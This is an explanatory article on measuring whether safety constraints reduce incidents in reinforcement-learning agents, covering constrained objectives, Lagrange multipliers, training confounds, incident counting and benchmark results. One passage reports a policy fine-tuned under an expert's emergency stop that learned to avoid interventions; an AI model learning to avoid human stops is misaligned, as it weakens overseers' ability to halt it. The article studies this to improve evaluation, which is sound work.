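# Testing whether a safety constraint reduced incidents in reinforcement-learning agents

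## What it means to say that a constraint reduced incidents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and gradually favours actions that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to cause few incidents. An incident is any event the designer counts as a safety failure, such as a collision, entry into a forbidden region or a breach of a speed limit. The usual tool is a safety constraint, which is any added mechanism meant to reduce incidents. Researchers commonly compare an agent trained with such a constraint against one trained without it, and commonly find that the constrained agent has the lower incident rate (incidents per unit of activity).

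When an agent trained with a safety constraint has a lower incident rate than one trained without it, readers usually conclude that the constraint reduced incidents. That conclusion follows only if no other difference in training could have lowered the rate.

### A robot among hazards

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a task named Point Goal. The robot is a small ball on a flat floor, surrounded by goal areas and, at the easiest level, twelve round hazard zones that it can roll through. At every time step, it receives an observation (its own motion, plus lidar and compass readings that locate goals and hazards) and picks an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a small neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. The reward is a number that the environment gives the robot after each step.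 The robot gets some reward for moving closer to a goal and a bonus for reaching one. An episode is one attempt at the task, here 1,000 steps, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it.

Training starts from a network with random weights. The algorithm in this example, proximal policy optimization (PPO), runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. It then repeats the cycle. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. It is one of many hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. The training budget is the number of environment steps and weight updates the agent receives, and Tomilin and colleagues allowed 500 million steps. A seed is the number that fixes every random draw in a run, from the starting weights to the sampled actions. Two runs that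 differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies, so Tomilin and colleagues ran each method with ten seeds and averaged the results.

The reward does not depend on the hazards. PPO agents trained on reward alone moved straight through them from one goal to the next.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, which returns a second number at each step to mark unsafe behaviour, and a cost limit *d*. Writing π for the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step *t*, and *T* for the last step of the episode, the problem is

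$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected cost per episode is at most *d*. Many papers add a discount factor that shrinks later terms, but the results they report are usually undiscounted sums like these.

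The limit applies to an average, so single episodes may go well over it. It is also rarely zero, so an agent that satisfies it may still have plenty of incidents. If the agent trained on reward alone already stays under *d*, the constraint is not binding, and the best policy is the same with or without it.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for keeping cost separate from reward. A designer who combines them into one number has to guess how much weight to give cost, and cannot check before training which weight yields which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

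### Kinds of constraint

A fixed penalty is the simplest mechanism. The designer subtracts a constant multiple of the cost from the reward and trains the agent as before, without setting a limit *d* on the cost. OpenAI's post *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine never changes and the trips pay well enough, the car can profit more by driving recklessly.

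In the same example, one can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the fine adjust until the car meets it. The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls while cost is below it. The agent maximises $J^R - \lambda J^C$, its expected return minus λ times its expected cost, in the notation of *Lagrangian Methods*, a manual page for the open-source library OmniSafe.

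A constrained policy update applies the limit within each learning step. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, in which the algorithm looks for the policy with the best predicted reward among those that stay close to the old policy and keep predicted cost within *d*. These predictions are approximate and can fail. Ray and colleagues found that this method broke the limit on virtually all of their tasks.

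Another approach gives the agent a safety budget for the episode and includes the remaining budget in its observation, so the policy can behave differently when little is left. The agent receives a penalty if it exceeds the budget.

A run-time filter checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. In the version that Zhao and colleagues include, the replacement is the nearest action whose predicted cost is acceptable. The policy itself may still propose unsafe actions as often as it would without the filter.

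Tomilin and colleagues ran all of these except the filter on Point Goal, with a limit of 25 per episode. FOCOPS is their example of a constrained policy update. Level 2 has smaller goals and replaces some hazard zones with solid obstacles.

| Method | Reward, level 1 | Cost, level 1 | Reward, level 2 | Cost, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 36.6 | 100.4 | 30.0 | 97.3 |
| Fixed penalty | 27.1 | 10.2 | 23.5 | 50.2 |
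| Lagrange multiplier | 34.3 | 24.9 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 73.3 | 24.6 |
| Safety budget | 33.9 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 126.9 |

At level 1, the multiplier worked as designed, keeping cost just under the limit with little loss of reward. The fixed penalty cut cost further than the limit required and lost reward as a result. At level 2, the same penalty weight left cost at twice the limit. The safety budget hardly constrained the agent.

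### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the controlled comparisons use three families of simulated tasks. One is Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. A robot (a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box across a cluttered floor, whose layout changes at random with every episode. By default, the cost is 1 at any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, hitting a fragile vase or pressing the wrong button, and 0 otherwise. Their experiments used a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, which allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5% of the time. This limit is a convention, and experimenters choose the limit themselves. The point and car agents trained for 10 million steps, with three seeds per method and hyperparameters tuned by hand, and Ray and colleagues warn against taking the results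 as the best each method could do.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on a maintained physics interface and kept the limit of 25 in its comparisons. It added robots, including a racing car with realistic steering, and speed tasks in which a running robot earns reward for going faster and incurs cost above a speed limit. The paper reports that on those tasks, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than plain PPO.

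CRAX runs similar tasks on a graphics processor, fast enough to make hundreds of long training runs practical. It also adds new tasks, such as walking under a low ceiling or with certain feet off the ground. The cost limit is again 25 per episode, though episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps. In several tasks, including Point Goal, cost grows with the depth of the intrusion, so a total of 25 no longer means 25 unsafe steps. Tomilin and colleagues also deliberately made most of the inherited tasks harder, and they caution against comparing absolute scores with those from the older suites.

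### The causal claim

To say that a constraint reduced incidents is to make a causal claim. The constraint's effect is the difference in incident rate, averaged over seeds, between two training procedures that differ only in whether they include the constraint. We average over seeds because the claim is about what a training procedure tends to produce, and a single pair of trained agents might differ by luck.

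"Everything else" covers the algorithm, the networks, the learning rate, the training budget, the tuning effort and the rule for choosing which saved copy of the policy to test. Some differences are unavoidable. An agent with a multiplier usually needs a second network to predict future cost, and the multiplier has its own learning rate. These parts count as part of the constraint because the baseline has no equivalent. The rest can be held equal, and Zhao and colleagues followed that principle in their benchmark by using the same underlying algorithm, network sizes and training procedure for every method.

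A training confound is a difference in how two agents were trained, other than the constraint, that also changes their incident rates. Write $R(\text{on}, h)$ for the seed-averaged incident rate with the constraint and training settings *h*, and $R(\text{off}, h)$ for the rate without it. If the constrained agent trained with settings $h_1$ and the baseline with $h_0$, the difference between them splits into two parts:

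$$R(\text{on},h_1)-R(\text{off},h_0)=\big[R(\text{on},h_1)-R(\text{off},h_1)\big]+\big[R(\text{off},h_1)-R(\text{off},h_0)\big].$$

If a constrained agent is also trained with different settings from the baseline, the difference in their incident rates combines the effect of the constraint with the effect the new settings would have had without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline has 100 collisions per thousand episodes and the constrained agent, trained at a lower learning rate, has 40. If an unconstrained agent at that lower rate would have had 55, the constraint accounts for 15 of the 60 collisions avoided. Finding the 55 requires training that third agent, because it can't be calculated from the two published figures.

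The second bracket can also be positive, in which case the confound hides part of a real effect. The first bracket depends on $h_1$. A constraint may reduce incidents a lot in a badly trained agent but only a little in a well-trained one, so its effect is always specific to particular settings.

Two implementations of nominally the same constraint can produce very different results. Ji and colleagues tested PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on their version of the point robot's goal task, using both their own implementation and the one from the Safety Gym project. Plain PPO ended at a cost of about 48 per episode. The constrained agent ended at about 38 with their implementation and 19 with Safety Gym's. The two implementations therefore differed by about 19, while adding the constraint in their own implementation lowered the cost by about 10. Some of the difference between implementations may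 be luck, since they used few seeds. But if a paper took its baseline from one code base and its constrained agent from the other, readers couldn't tell how much of the change in cost came from the constraint.

On level 2 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a return of 73.3, while PPO trained on reward alone earned 30.0. A limit only removes policies from consideration, so it cannot raise the best achievable return. Plain PPO must therefore have stopped far short of the best policy available to it, and something in FOCOPS made it learn better. That could be the constraint itself, if avoiding solid obstacles kept the robot from getting stuck, or it could equally be the update rule, which differs from PPO's. The safety-budget agent also doubled PPO's reward while incurring a higher cost than PPO, so avoiding hazards is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either way, the fall in cost from 97.3 to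 24.6 does not isolate the effect of the limit. Isolating it would require a baseline that uses FOCOPS's own update rule and is trained on reward alone.

### Confounds and mechanisms

A constraint works by changing how an agent behaves, so some differences between the constrained and unconstrained agents are part of its effect rather than confounds. Tomilin and colleagues plotted the paths of two Point Goal agents. The agent trained with plain PPO drove through the hazards and reached 33 goals in the episode, while the agent trained with a constrained method went around most of the hazards and reached 31. The constraint lowers cost through these detours, so they are part of its effect.

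A driving agent may drive slowly because the constraint penalizes collisions, or because its learning rate was too low for it to learn to drive fast. The slow driving is part of the constraint's effect only in the first case. Observing the speed can't distinguish the two cases, so the test is whether the agent would still have slowed down if the researcher had switched on the constraint and changed nothing else.

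An analyst should therefore equalise confounds between the two agents, but not mechanisms. For example, if the constraint reduces incidents partly by slowing the agent, comparing the agents only at matched speeds removes some of the effect being measured. Extra training steps are a confound, even if the constrained agent needed them to bring its cost below the limit, because the baseline could have had them too.

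A constraint can reduce incidents in an undesirable way. On Safety Gym's four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier removed nearly all of the excess cost but ended with a return of roughly zero. The constraint may well have caused the drop in incidents by preventing the robot from learning its task.

Cost can also fall when the constraint has no apparent way to lower it. On the easiest version of CRAX's low-ceiling task, the limit is not binding. Plain PPO ended at a cost of 20.2, and Tomilin and colleagues report that none of the four constrained methods whose training they tracked ever exceeded 25. Their multiplier started at zero and could rise only when cost passed the limit, so it should have stayed at zero and left the constrained agent an ordinary PPO agent. But that agent ended at a cost of 6.4, with about half of PPO's reward. Perhaps brief excursions over the limit in single runs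 raised the multiplier without showing in the reported curves. Otherwise the difference came from seeds or details of the code, and a results table would still show a two-thirds reduction in cost for the constrained agent.

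## Defining and counting incidents

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity over which they are counted. Before comparing two agents' rates, a researcher has to decide which events to count, how to count an event that lasts several time steps, how to measure exposure, and whether an episode ends when an incident happens. Any of these decisions can change which agent has the lower rate.

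### What event counts

The standard suites assign cost to events of very different severity. In the suite that Ji and colleagues built, a robot incurs cost for hazard zones and vases, and also for touching a pillar or crossing a boundary wall. On a task with a robotic hand, it incurs cost when a finger joint turns more than 10 degrees, although the joint can turn 20 degrees in either direction. An episode cost of 25 is hard to interpret without knowing which of these events produced it.

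Even an incident as simple as a collision has to be defined before it can be counted. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding two pillars that it could not observe. Hao recorded a collision whenever the tip of the arm was inside a pillar's radius and no higher than its top, so contact between a pillar and the rest of the arm did not count.

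Collision counts also leave out how close an agent came to colliding. Hao's agents came within 9.6 mm of the pillars when the reward penalised only collisions, and kept 47.9 mm away when it also penalised closeness. Neither distance counts as a collision, but when Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, the first group reached the goal without a collision in fewer than 10% of episodes, and the second group in more than 88%. A record of the closest approach would have shown the difference between the groups before Hao widened the pillars.

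Counting only the events covered by the cost function favours the constrained agent. For example, an agent trained to avoid hazard zones may take detours that knock over vases. If vases carry no cost, the results will show fewer hazard-zone entries but omit the knocked-over vases. It is safer to decide which events to count before training, use the same detection code for both agents, and include at least one harmful event that the cost function omits.

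### One long contact or many

Cost that accrues at every unsafe step measures how long an agent was unsafe. Suppose agent A enters ten hazard zones for 2 steps each, while agent B gets stuck in one zone for 40 steps. A has half as many unsafe steps as B (20 versus 40) but ten times as many entries, so which agent looks safer depends on the measure. An agent trained to reduce per-step cost can do so by leaving hazards sooner, without entering fewer of them.

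When entries are counted, a robot that wobbles on the edge of a zone registers a new one each time it crosses, so a researcher needs a rule for merging contacts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* that a robot stuck against an obstacle often repeats nearly the same action, so a single failed behaviour produces many collisions. Their optional filter keeps a collision in the training data only if the robot's heading has changed by at least a set angle since the previous one. The same rule could separate incidents in a test, as could a minimum gap of a few steps between contacts.

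### What to divide by

Consider an invented comparison between two driving agents.

| | Unconstrained | Constrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Distance | 500 km | 200 km | −60% |
| Collisions per episode | 0.010 | 0.006 | −40% |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.020 | 0.030 | +50% |

The two rates differ by the distance driven per episode. The ratio of collisions per episode equals the ratio of collisions per kilometre multiplied by the ratio of distances:

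$$\frac{0.006}{0.010}=\frac{0.030}{0.020}\times\frac{200}{500},\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.6=1.5\times0.4 .$$

The constrained agent had fewer collisions per episode only because it drove less. Each kilometre was more dangerous than before. (With sixteen collisions in all, chance could account for either change.)

The fall in collisions per episode may still be a real effect of the constraint, but whether it is useful depends on the job. If people will make the same journeys whichever agent drives, it makes sense to count collisions per kilometre or per completed trip. If the baseline finished 900 of its trips and the constrained agent finished 300, collisions per completed trip rose from 0.011 to 0.020. For a robot that patrols a warehouse for a fixed shift, collisions per hour are a better measure.

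Simulation studies usually measure exposure in time steps, but that doesn't solve this problem. When every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the rate per step is the rate per episode divided by 1,000, and a parked robot accumulates as much exposure as a moving one.

### Whether an incident ends the episode

If a collision ends the episode, the count leaves out any repeat collisions, which usually makes the worse agent look safer than it is. Suppose each agent runs for 100 full-length episodes. The baseline collides four times in each of 50 episodes, and the constrained agent collides once in each of 40. The totals are 200 and 40, a reduction of 80%. If the first collision had ended each episode, the totals would have been 50 and 40, a reduction of 20%.

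Ending an episode early also reduces exposure. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained a one-legged hopping robot under a speed limit, in an environment that can end an episode early. Early in training, one method had a consistently lower episode cost than another, but its episodes were also much shorter, so it had less time to incur cost.

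Some algorithms stop the episode once cost passes a set amount. *OmniSafe* (2023), which introduced the library of that name, notes that this is why some of these algorithms have a reported cost of exactly 25.00. Such a score leaves out any cost the policy would have incurred in the remaining steps, so it isn't comparable with the cost of a baseline that ran to the end.

The rule for ending episodes affects learning as well as counting. Many algorithms learn a value *Q*, the expected future return from taking action *a* in state *s*. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training driving agents without resets, gives the target toward which the algorithm adjusts *Q* after each step:

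$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,(1-c_t)\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a') .$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and $c_t$ is 1 if the step caused a collision and 0 otherwise. At a collision, the second term is zero, so the agent learns to expect no further reward. If it would otherwise have earned a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99, the collision loses it about 100 in discounted future reward. An agent trained "on reward alone" therefore has a strong incentive to avoid collisions, even without an explicit penalty. Comparing a constrained agent with this baseline measures only what the constraint adds to that incentive.

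An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates this incentive. The researchers fine-tuned an existing policy while an expert could trigger an emergency stop, and they set the additional reward for fine-tuning to zero. When a stop counted as the end of the task, the policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers recommend treating a stop as truncation instead, which ends the episode but still includes the estimated value of the next state in the update, so the agent loses nothing by being stopped.

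The incentive reverses when rewards are negative. Hao's agents lose reward at every step in proportion to their distance from the goal, so a crash that ends the episode also ends the losses. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, the baseline's collision rate reached 100%, so Hao let episodes continue after a collision. Against that baseline, almost any safety term would have appeared to reduce collisions greatly.

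Letting episodes continue after a collision also affects what agents learn. A baseline that often crashes gets more practice at backing away and carrying on than a constrained agent that rarely does. This practice can reduce the baseline's second and third collisions, while the constrained agent may stay stuck when it crashes. The extra time near obstacles can also improve avoidance. Wang and colleagues allowed two collisions per training episode instead of one, while still ending every test episode at the first collision. Averaged over ten seeds, success rose from 0.93 to 0.96 on the training map and from 0.74 to 0.80 on a new one. Success means reaching the goal without a collision or a timeout, so part of the gain may come from fewer timeouts. If only one of two agents trained under the looser rule, the rule would confound the comparison between them.

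A constraint can also change how much experience an agent gets. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), collisions ended 8.6% of training episodes for the baseline agent and none for the agent with safety supervision. The paper attributes the supervised agent's faster early learning to the extra experience. If both agents were trained for the same number of episodes, the supervised agent would get more steps.

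The two agents should have the same rule for ending episodes during training and the same rule during testing, though the training and test rules can differ. If test episodes stop at the first collision, dividing the number of collisions by the distance driven gives a rate of first collisions that is interpretable even when episodes differ in length.

### Equal cost, different patterns

The usual limit constrains mean episode cost, which does not show how the cost is spread within and between episodes. Three other measures describe the spread or combine it with task performance.

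Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use two of them. They study tasks in which any unsafe step is a failure, so they report the share of episodes with zero cost, which they call safety probability. They also define safe reward, the average return after setting the return of every episode with any cost to zero. For *N* episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$,

$$\text{zero-cost share}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad \text{safe reward}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0],$$

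where $\mathbf 1[C_i=0]$ is 1 for an episode without cost and 0 for any other.

Eckel and colleagues proposed expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which measures how long an agent stays unsafe without a break. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the largest fraction in each batch of episodes collected between updates, and average these maximums over all batches. They designed EMCC to describe behaviour during training, but the same calculation works for a finished policy.

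Suppose two agents each complete five test episodes of 100 steps, with a return of 20 in every episode. Agent A has ten isolated unsafe steps in each episode. Agent B has four episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 50 unsafe steps in a row.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 10 | 10 |
| Zero-cost share | 0 | 0.8 |
| Safe reward | 0 | 16 |
| Longest unsafe run, as a fraction of the episode | 0.01 | 0.50 |

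B is better by two measures and A by another. If each unsafe step means hitting a pedestrian, most people would prefer B, because four in five of its episodes have no unsafe steps. If an unsafe step means that a motor is running hot, A's brief periods of overheating may be harmless, while B's long one may destroy the motor. The choice of measure therefore has to depend on what an unsafe step represents.

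All of these measures can mislead. The zero-cost share falls as episodes get longer. An agent with a 0.1% chance of an incident at each step completes about 82% of 200-step episodes without an incident, but only 37% of 1,000-step episodes. Safe reward has stranger properties, which appear in Wagner and colleagues' results for a point robot on the hardest version of Safety-Gymnasium's goal task. All the methods below are constrained. TRPO is a relative of PPO that explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy, and SB-TRPO and C-TRPO are TRPO variants with built-in constraints.

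| Method | Return | Mean cost | Zero-cost share | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 | −2.2 |

FOCOPS has the highest safe reward, although it was unsafe in two thirds of its episodes, because its clean episodes had such high returns. Wagner and colleagues therefore name a best safe reward only among methods with zero cost in at least half of their episodes. C-TRPO's safe reward is higher than its return because replacing an unsafe episode's negative return with zero raises the average. When returns can be negative, an agent can improve its safe reward by having an incident.

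EMCC tends to be higher when a batch has more episodes, because the largest of ten fractions is usually larger than a single one. Eckel and colleagues used at least ten episodes per batch for some algorithms and one for others. On the hopping task, they found that the method with short, low-cost episodes was the more dangerous of the two early in training, but that method also had the larger batches, which weakens the finding.

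Another of their comparisons holds up better. The agent had to get near the centre of a circular forbidden zone without entering it. CPO, the best-known constrained policy update, and WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes, had the same overall share of unsafe training steps, 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO did better on EMCC, with 0.20 against WCSAC's 0.50, even though CPO had the larger batches. After training, WCSAC did better, with a mean cost of 0.01 against CPO's 8.28, which was above the limit of 5. Neither ranking is secure with three seeds per method, but the first measures safety during training and the second measures safety afterwards.

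An agent can also get a low EMCC by crossing a forbidden zone quickly. On the same task, TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest late EMCC, 0.19, because it drove straight through the zone. Its final cost was 9 in episodes of up to 50 steps, which is consistent with one nine-step crossing per episode.

### Safety without the task

An agent that stands still in a safe place has no incidents, and trained agents come close to this surprisingly often. Safety Gym's four-legged robot did so when trained with a multiplier. Ji and colleagues report a cost and a reward of 0.00 for two other constrained methods on their version of Safety Gym's goal task. On Wagner and colleagues' hopping task, which limits the robot's speed, C-TRPO kept its cost near zero but had a return of only 4.2. CPO also had zero cost on that task, with a return of 880, so the robot could obey the speed limit without giving up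 hopping.

An agent can avoid incidents by doing nothing, so a measure of task success must accompany every incident rate. Hao's safe success rate is the share of episodes that reach the goal without a collision, so an agent that never moves scores zero. But this combined figure does not show whether an agent failed by crashing or by stopping. Counting the episodes in each of four groups is more informative: completed without an incident, completed with an incident, unfinished without an incident, and unfinished with an incident. Readers can use these counts to calculate the safe success rate and the share of incident-free episodes that were unfinished.

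### Comparing safety and reward together

When one agent is safer and another does the task better, ranking them requires a judgment about how much reward a given amount of safety is worth. In a Pareto comparison, the researcher avoids ranking them and reports every Pareto-efficient agent, meaning every agent for which no other agent has both higher reward and lower cost. All four methods in Wagner and colleagues' table above are efficient relative to each other, so choosing among them still requires that judgment.

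Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, go a step further. They tested constrained agents on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants, where cost comes from breaking operating limits. After finding the efficient agents, they score each one by

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are reward and cost rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each environment, and α is the weight on reward. They calculate the score for 101 values of α from 0 to 1 and name as best the agent that wins over the largest part of that range.

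The rescaling makes the result depend on which other agents are compared. Suppose agent P earns 100 at a cost of 50, and agent Q earns 80 at a cost of 0. With only these two, P's rescaled reward and cost are both 1 and Q's are both 0, so P scores higher whenever α exceeds 0.5. Adding a third agent that earns 0 at a cost of 1,000 lowers P's rescaled cost to 0.05 and raises Q's rescaled reward to 0.8. P now scores higher than Q whenever α exceeds 0.2, although neither agent has changed. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour high-reward methods.

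It also doesn't show whether an agent met the cost limit. In their results, TRPO with a multiplier was Pareto-efficient in seven environments but met the limit of 25 in only five, so at least two of its efficient results broke the limit. They also named it best on two scheduling problems that no agent solved to reasonable optimality, which they define as a reward within 35% of the optimum and a violation below 25.

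Ji and colleagues instead divide cost by the limit, so any value above 1 is a breach, regardless of which other methods are in the table. They divide reward by plain PPO's reward, which works less well when PPO does badly. On one box-pushing task, a constrained method has a normalised reward of 5.30, and a reader can't tell from that figure alone whether the method pushed the box well or PPO hardly pushed it.

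Raw values avoid these problems and let readers apply their own weights. The following is a minimum set for each agent in a comparison.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Event | The exact detection rule, the same for every agent, and at least one harmful event outside the cost function |
| Duration | Unsafe steps and separate incidents, with the rule for merging contacts |
| Exposure | Episodes, time, distance where it applies, and completed tasks, with the reason for the main choice |
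| Episode ending | What ends an episode in training and in testing, whether the learning update treats it as final, and the mean episode length |
| Counts | Incidents and exposure for each seed, with training incidents listed separately from test incidents |
| Pattern | Mean episode cost beside its limit, the zero-cost share, and the longest unsafe run |
| Task | Return, and the number of episodes that were completed or unfinished, with and without an incident |
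| Trade-off | Unscaled reward or task success plotted against incident rate, and the rescaling range for any combined score |

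## How the learning rate changes incident rates

Two agents trained under the same safety constraint can have different incident rates because they learned at different speeds. An agent with a Lagrange multiplier has two learning rates. The policy learning rate controls how far each update moves the networks. An unconstrained baseline also has a policy learning rate, so a difference between the two agents' policy learning rates is a training confound. The multiplier learning rate controls how quickly the penalty weight changes, and it counts as part of the constraint.

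### How far each update moves the policy

After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates a gradient *g*, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights θ would improve the objective fastest. It then moves the weights in that direction, with η as the policy learning rate:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\eta\,g .$$

Suppose a driving agent has one adjustable number *x*, the distance in metres at which it passes a parked car. Its objective is $-(x-1)^2$, so the best distance is 1 m. The gradient is $-2(x-1)$, so with learning rate η, each update multiplies the error by $1-2\eta$. The agent starts at 0.5 m. If η is 0.01, it still passes at 0.67 m after 20 updates. If η is 0.5, it reaches 1 m in one update. If η is 1, it alternates between 1.5 m and 0.5 m forever, so at half of its checkpoints it passes as close as it did before training.

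Real policies have thousands of weights, and a batch of episodes gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. The estimate is also reliable only for policies close to the one that collected the batch. A large step can produce a much worse policy, which then collects the next batch.

*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) reports problems at both low and high learning rates. The experiments trained PPO with a multiplier on four simulated tasks with a ball or a car, using five runs for each learning rate. At 0.0001, training was stable but slow, and final performance was the worst on all four tasks. Performance was better at 0.00025. At 0.001, either return and cost fluctuated widely or average performance was worse than at 0.0005.

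### When an unskilled agent looks safe

With a fixed training budget, a low learning rate leaves the agent unskilled, though longer training may compensate. An unskilled agent may have many incidents or few, depending on what it does instead of the task.

On CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit. At the easiest level, FOCOPS had a cost of 3.1, compared with 1,153 for plain PPO. But its reward was only 228, compared with PPO's 5,376. Tomilin and colleagues report that FOCOPS barely learned the task, so its cost was low because the robot hardly walked. PPO with a multiplier earned a reward of 2,443 at a cost of 12, so it was possible to walk and still keep the cost low.

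An unskilled agent that moves a lot can have the opposite problem. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to push one cube to a target without hitting another. The agent trained on reward alone had a return of 0.16 and was unsafe in 12.6% of steps, while their own constrained method had a return of 0.96 and was unsafe in 0.17%. Since the constrained agent had the higher return, the reward-only agent must have learned badly. Some of its collisions may have come from lack of skill, which better training would have reduced without any constraint. It is unknown whether its learning rate was the cause.

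Incidents can also rise and then fall as an agent improves, because it may learn to head for the goal before it learns to steer around obstacles. The later fall happens only if the agent has some reason to avoid obstacles, such as losing reward when a collision ends the episode. If hazards don't affect the reward, a more skilled agent may cross more of them. It is therefore hard to predict from a baseline's learning rate whether its incidents will rise or fall.

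Chen and colleagues' most detailed sweep used a car task with a cost limit of 10. Every row below uses the same multiplier rule and limit. The figures are means over five runs, shown with the spread between runs.

| Policy learning rate | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 421 ± 41 | 9.6 ± 4.9 |
| 0.00008 | 493 ± 16 | 7.7 ± 5.3 |
| 0.0001 | 510 ± 14 | 9.2 ± 6.1 |
| 0.00025 | 538 ± 9 | 12.5 ± 11.0 |
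| 0.0004 | 545 ± 5 | 15.2 ± 7.5 |
| 0.0006 | 540 ± 19 | 10.0 ± 10.9 |
| 0.0008 | 536 ± 13 | 6.4 ± 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 530 ± 16 | 1.3 ± 1.1 |

Cost is 92% lower at a learning rate of 0.001 than at 0.0004, while return is only 3% lower. If a paper had compared an agent trained at 0.0004 with one trained at 0.001 that also had a new safety mechanism, the mechanism would have appeared to remove nearly all incidents with almost no loss of reward. These two rows are the extremes of eight, so comparing them exaggerates the typical effect. The spreads are also wide, so much of the variation in the other rows could be chance.

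### The multiplier update and overshoot

After each batch, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(\hat C_k-d)\big),$$

where $\hat C_k$ is the measured mean episode cost, *d* is the cost limit and $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier learning rate. Suppose that the multiplier starts at zero, cost stays at 45 and the limit is 25. The excess is 20, so a rate of 0.01 adds 0.2 per update, and the multiplier reaches 1 after 5 updates. At a rate of 0.001, it takes 50 updates. Until then, the agent trains with a weaker penalty and has more incidents.

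In real training, cost responds to the penalty, but with a delay. The following invented sequence uses the rate of 0.01.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | 45 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| New multiplier | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The multiplier rises while cost is above the limit, so it peaks when cost falls to the limit. The penalty is then stronger than needed, and cost keeps falling. Later the multiplier falls too far and cost climbs again. A researcher who tested the agent at update 7 would report a cost of 10, although cost was still oscillating.

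A simplified model shows how the two learning rates interact. Let *x* be cost minus the limit, and let λ* be the multiplier that would hold cost steady. Suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-a(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta_\lambda x ,$$

where *a* measures how quickly the policy responds to the penalty and is proportional to the policy learning rate. If cost starts at the limit and the multiplier starts at zero, the solution is

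$$x=\lambda^*\sqrt{\frac{a}{\eta_\lambda}}\,\sin(\omega t),\qquad \lambda=\lambda^*\big(1-\cos(\omega t)\big),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{a\,\eta_\lambda}.$$

Raising the multiplier learning rate a hundredfold makes the swings in cost a tenth as large and ten times as frequent. The multiplier also swings faster, but still between 0 and twice λ*. Raising the policy learning rate makes the swings in cost larger. Their size depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a multiplier learning rate that works with one policy learning rate may work badly with another.

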